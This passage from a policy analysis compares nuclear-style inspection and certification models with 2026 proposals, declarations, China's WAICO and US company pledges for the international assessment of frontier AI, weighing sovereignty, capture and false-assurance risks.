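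A US-led plan also has a discouraging precedent in the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one of the studies in Hatz's review. China could object to Altman's forum for the same reason.

### Safety standards and visiting experts

The IAEA also helps countries to prevent nuclear accidents, under very different rules. Its safety standards cover matters such as reactor design, emergency planning and the independence of regulators. They are generally advisory, although many governments build them into national law. A government can invite a team of foreign experts to review a power station or the national regulator against the standards. The team makes recommendations, and a second team often visits later to see what has changed.

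| Question | Safeguards | Safety standards and missions |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Member states, through the treaty, the Board and their agreements with the IAEA | Committees of national experts, with the Board approving the main requirements |
| Who does the assessing? | IAEA inspectors | IAEA staff and experts from other countries |
| Who checks the assessors? | The Board oversees the agency | The IAEA manages the missions itself |
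| Who must accept the result? | Nobody automatically, but many exporters require safeguards | Nobody |
| What follows failure? | The Board can refer a state to the Security Council | Recommendations and often a return visit |

The missions are closer to what an AI assessor does. Experts can't measure a reactor's safety directly, so they judge it by examining the reactor's design, records and staff. Assessors could examine an AI developer in much the same way, asking who can stop a release and whether managers act on bad test results. Hatz found that researchers who draw on nuclear safety regulation are fairly optimistic about applying it to AI. For example, they borrow the idea that a developer should have to show that risks are below a set level before it goes ahead, rather than a regulator having to prove danger.

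But a voluntary mission can miss a serious weakness or leave it in place. In 2007 an IAEA team found that Japan's nuclear regulator was effectively independent of the government agency that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator. A government with something to hide can also decline to invite a team.

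The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires its members to report on the safety of their nuclear power stations, normally every three years, and to answer questions from other members. The United States, China and Russia all take part, and the Convention does not require them to admit foreign inspectors. The United States and China might accept a similar duty for AI, but other governments would have to judge the reports without seeing the models.

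## Proposals for an international assessment body for AI

Few proposals for an international AI body would have it inspect developers itself, as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Most would leave that to national regulators or independent evaluators, while the international body set standards and checked that countries followed them. In 2026, two groups of governments endorsed parts of this idea, China founded its own organisation, and the leading companies signed voluntary pledges.

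### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, an approach they call jurisdictional certification. They based it partly on ICAO and FATF. It would work in four steps:

1. The organisation and national regulators write minimum standards for overseeing AI.

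2. Each government puts the standards into its own law. In one version, it would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

3. The organisation assesses each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the countries that pass.

4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

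Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade ban a condition of certification. Governments are often slow to punish one another because each would like the others to bear the cost. Suppose 30 countries have certificates and a 31st loses its own for failing to supervise a developer. Each of the 30 might want to keep buying that developer's cheap models, but any that did would risk losing its certificate and its access to the other 29 markets. But if a few large markets left, the arrangement could collapse.

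The ban would also be hard to apply. It would clearly cover a robot that contains an uncertified model, but perhaps not a chair that a factory designed using one. A model that people use over the internet never passes through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that export controls would have to change to deal with it.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have held several AI summits since then without creating it. Trager and colleagues also expected the leading AI countries to introduce licensing and liability laws, which the organisation could then harmonise. The US federal government is keeping to self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The threshold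 that Trager and colleagues gave as an example also looks low now, since the EU's is ten times higher and the American state laws' is 100 times higher, though they did say that it would need adjusting.

The link between safety and trade has lasted better. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, suggests that an international body could make market access depend on meeting global standards. Developers would first have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross agreed red lines.

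### Four kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares four possible institutions. Several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

| Institution | What it would do | Main difficulties | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | Political pressure and a shortage of research | The UN scientific panel |
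| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Slow procedures and persuading states to join | None, though ISO and the network of government institutes do small parts of the work |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones | None, though Guterres has proposed a fund |
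| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers, computing power and models for safety research | Getting access to models and drawing safety staff away from developers | None on this scale |

The commission has made the most progress, probably because it requires the least from governments. Ho and colleagues doubted that a panel with broad political representation could reach scientific agreement. The UN panel did agree on a report within months, although one of its co-chairs described the findings as a minimum.

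The governance organisation is the only one of the four that would check compliance, and it remains the furthest from being set up. Part of the reason, according to Ho and colleagues, is that a body with many members hears more views but sets standards slowly, while AI changes quickly. They suggest that small groups of leading or like-minded states might have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that such a group may find it harder to bring in other countries later.

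### The September statement

On 21 September 2026, the leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

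The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.

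3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

The first request is weaker than it sounds because the leaders asked companies to make testing mandatory in their own protocols and did not promise laws requiring it. A developer could therefore comply by writing its own rule and later change it. The leaders also did not define the thresholds in the third request. Even so, in no earlier declaration in the recent series did so many heads of government ask for both outside evaluation and a possible body to verify it.

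Some campaigners wanted faster action. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute that companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI).

### The Paris Call

Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A Dutch copy from the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, omits one company, Sakana AI, and adds "verification" to a list of urgent subjects.

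The developers promised to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that had never used outside evaluators could argue that refusing them was consistent with its existing practices. Elsewhere in the document, all the signatories commit more firmly to independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities, so a government could hold developers to the stricter wording.

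The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could help countries without assessors. If OpenAI and Mistral AI both published their findings this way, a regulator in Sierra Leone could compare them without testing either company's models. But the text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive, and it sets no deadlines.

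Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. CeSIA, the French safety centre, complained that the Call is too weak, and it indeed sets no shared limit on risk.

The five questions show how far both documents are from a working scheme like the one Trager and colleagues proposed.

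| Question | Jurisdictional certification | September statement | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The new organisation, with national regulators | Governments and regional organisations, and perhaps later a new institution | Signatories develop a common framework, while national authorities set or recognise safety standards |
| Who does the assessing? | The organisation assesses countries, and national regulators oversee companies | Qualified evaluators | Qualified independent evaluators, where appropriate |
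| Who checks the assessors? | The organisation checks the national regulators | Not specified | National authorities have general oversight |
| Who must accept the result? | Certified countries, through their trade laws | Nobody | Nobody |
| What follows failure? | The country loses its certificate and its access to markets | Not specified | Not specified |

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

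On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai that China had proposed a year earlier. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

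Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) commit themselves to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's summary of the agreement does not mention testing or inspection, so WAICO may be mainly a forum for development and diplomacy. It could still add an assessment programme later, and China has many of the engineers and models it would need.

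Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. He argued that every country needs a say in how the world governs AI. WAICO gives its members a more direct say than the G7 does, but it includes only one of the two countries that produce most of the leading models.

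Countries can belong to one group and support another. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership in founding WAICO in July, then signed the September statement. Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO and candidates for OECD membership.

### Company pledges

American developers have promised to undergo independent audits without a treaty or new law requiring them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that they also promised internal controls, internal monitoring and board oversight. The commitment is voluntary but leaves room for a later federal law.

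The White House has since given companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They must also have internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by the end of January 2027. Nobody outside the process knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

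This is much faster than Illinois, where the duty to hire an auditor starts in 2028. The code also covers Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call. But the companies have about three months to hire auditors, and critics of the Illinois law point out that the profession barely exists. The developers will also be their auditors' customers, and a foreign regulator has no particular reason to accept the results. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the code as a path towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves questions unanswered.

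Outsiders may learn little from a voluntary scheme. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An assessor in another country could not copy its methods or judge their quality.

The Dumfries House Principles, which companies agreed to in December, are more general. They resulted from a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them. LaCasse reports that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The ten principles cover human control, fairness, dignity and the environment, and call for models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is unclear whether they are binding. An auditor would need much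 more detail to test a model for honesty, so the principles could at best guide the people who write a standard.

### Sovereignty and competition

Some governments object to any foreign body that would judge their laws. Trager and colleagues try to limit the intrusion by letting each country choose how to meet the standards and leaving all penalties to its own authorities. This answers the objection well for a large country, which could refuse to join and still find buyers for its AI. A small country that depends on exports would have less choice, because it could lose access to its main markets if it stayed out. Aviation standards put similar pressure on small countries, but those countries had decades to adjust.

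A second worry is that careful countries will fall behind careless ones. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a six-week assessment would leave a developer's AI with a task length about 24% shorter than that of an equally capable rival that skipped it (1 − 2^(−1.4/3.6) ≈ 0.24). The loss would be smaller if the developer kept working on its next model during the assessment, as it normally would.

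If both companies had to wait, neither would lose ground to the other. The employees draw a similar conclusion in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. This reasoning holds only if the rules cover both American and Chinese developers and each side can detect cheating by the other. Ho and colleagues expect some states to be especially reluctant to join the most demanding agreements because they fear secret violations.

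### Capture and exclusion

Large developers could shape an international body to suit themselves, because they employ many of the experts it would need and have already helped design the proposals. For example, two of Trager's co-authors worked for Microsoft. This is a reason to look carefully at who would vote in such a body, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its members vote in three equally weighted chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. If an AI body copied this, 50 companies in one chamber would have no more voting weight than five consumer groups in another. The companies could still win by persuading a second chamber, and they would probably have more staff to do so.

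If certification requires a skilled regulator, poorer countries that cannot afford one may lose their export markets despite having done nothing dangerous. Trager and colleagues would let such a country ask the international organisation to monitor its companies directly, while the country kept the power to punish them. If a Kenyan start-up trained a model for diagnosing crop diseases and wanted to sell it in Europe, the organisation's staff could examine the company, and Kenya would not need to build an agency for one or two developers. Foreign buyers might also trust the organisation's monitoring more than a new national regulator's.

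The same countries would want a say in the rules. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while giving other states a voice. The United States and China may not join without such an arrangement. But it would give the most influence to the governments with the most to lose from strict standards, so the other members would need enough votes to stop them from weakening a standard.

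### Secrets and false assurance

Certifying countries protects trade secrets better than inspecting companies, because foreign officials do not have to enter a developer's offices. Trager and colleagues chose this design partly for that reason, noting that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. However, the organisation, like any peer reviewer, could miss whatever the national regulator had missed or covered up.

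Counting chips could reduce the trade-off, but it shows little about what a model might do. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated systems might eventually inspect large training runs without revealing secrets.

The most serious objection is that a certificate could persuade people to trust a dangerous model. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by advisers to the United Nations, warns that even developers have difficulty directly verifying many properties of their own models. It adds that current methods for studying a model's inner workings cannot reliably demonstrate those properties to anyone else.

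An international certificate does harm when it replaces better checks. Suppose ten models are dangerous, and customers' own checks would catch five of them. If customers stop checking because they trust an international test that catches only three, seven dangerous models go undetected instead of five. If the test catches seven, only three go undetected, even though customers have stopped checking. That number should fall further if customers keep checking.

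Starting with narrow statements would therefore be safer for an international body. It could report that a named version of a model had failed to help novices with a biological weapon in a particular test, and give the statement an expiry date. Certifying a whole country is riskier because a buyer could easily mistake a statement about the regulator for one about the product.

### Three routes to a common system

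Governments could build a common system through the OECD, the UN or a group of willing states. Each would involve a different trade-off between speed and breadth of membership.

| | OECD first, others later | UN from the start | Club of willing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would join? | Up to 38 members at first, then other countries that meet the conditions | Any of the 193 UN members | Any country that accepts the terms, perhaps starting with signatories of the September statement |
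| Who could block it? | Any OECD member | No single state in the General Assembly, though the United States or China could refuse to take part | No outsider, while insiders' power would depend on the voting rules |
| How fast could it act? | About a year for a Recommendation, and probably longer for a binding Decision | Probably two years or more, and longer still for a treaty | Perhaps six months to a year to set up, though testing would take longer to organise |

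The shared system for chemical data is a good precedent for the OECD route. Trager and colleagues also list the OECD's work with the G7 among the initiatives that regulators could build on. The OECD route would bring in the United States early if the US government agreed. Its main weakness is that an OECD Decision could pass only if the United States agreed or abstained.

Thirteen of the first 20 countries to sign the September statement belong to the OECD. The other seven, which include Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, would have to wait or accept rules they had not helped write. In the chemical system, the OECD took 16 years from the first binding act to set a procedure for non-members. An AI scheme could avoid this by setting the procedure at the start and letting future participants help draft the standard. China would still have little reason to join a system built by a group that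 excludes it.

Going through the UN would give every country a seat from the start, and the September signatories asked governments to explore this route. A majority of the General Assembly could create a body over American opposition, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. But the body could not examine a developer unless the developer or its home government allowed it. A treaty could require states to grant access, but only those that joined. Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organisation they propose should belong to the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear weapons.

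The club would be the quickest option. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work six months after governments announced in Seoul that they intended to cooperate. Eight of its ten members, all but South Korea and the United States, appear in the September statement or the Dutch copy of the Paris Call. These eight could agree to accept one another's test reports without waiting for anyone else. Belfield expected the network's institutes to carry out most evaluations of advanced models.

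A club that included the EU would have leverage over developers. If a company with $10 billion in revenue earned 30% of it in the club's markets, it would have $3 billion a year at stake, while assessing four releases would cost $4 million. The company would almost certainly agree to the tests, even if its own government had refused to join. That government might treat the requirement as a trade barrier, which could deter some members. A club also needs members with technical staff and computing power, or it will only collect reports that developers have written.

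The larger risk is that two clubs form, one around the institutes and one around WAICO, each with its own certificate. A developer selling in both would again pay for two assessments, and countries might choose between them for political reasons. Members could reduce this risk by using ISO test methods, which American and Chinese experts both help to write, and by admitting any country that meets published conditions. Kazakhstan, Brazil and Indonesia, which have ties to both sides, would have good reason to ask for a test report that both clubs accept.
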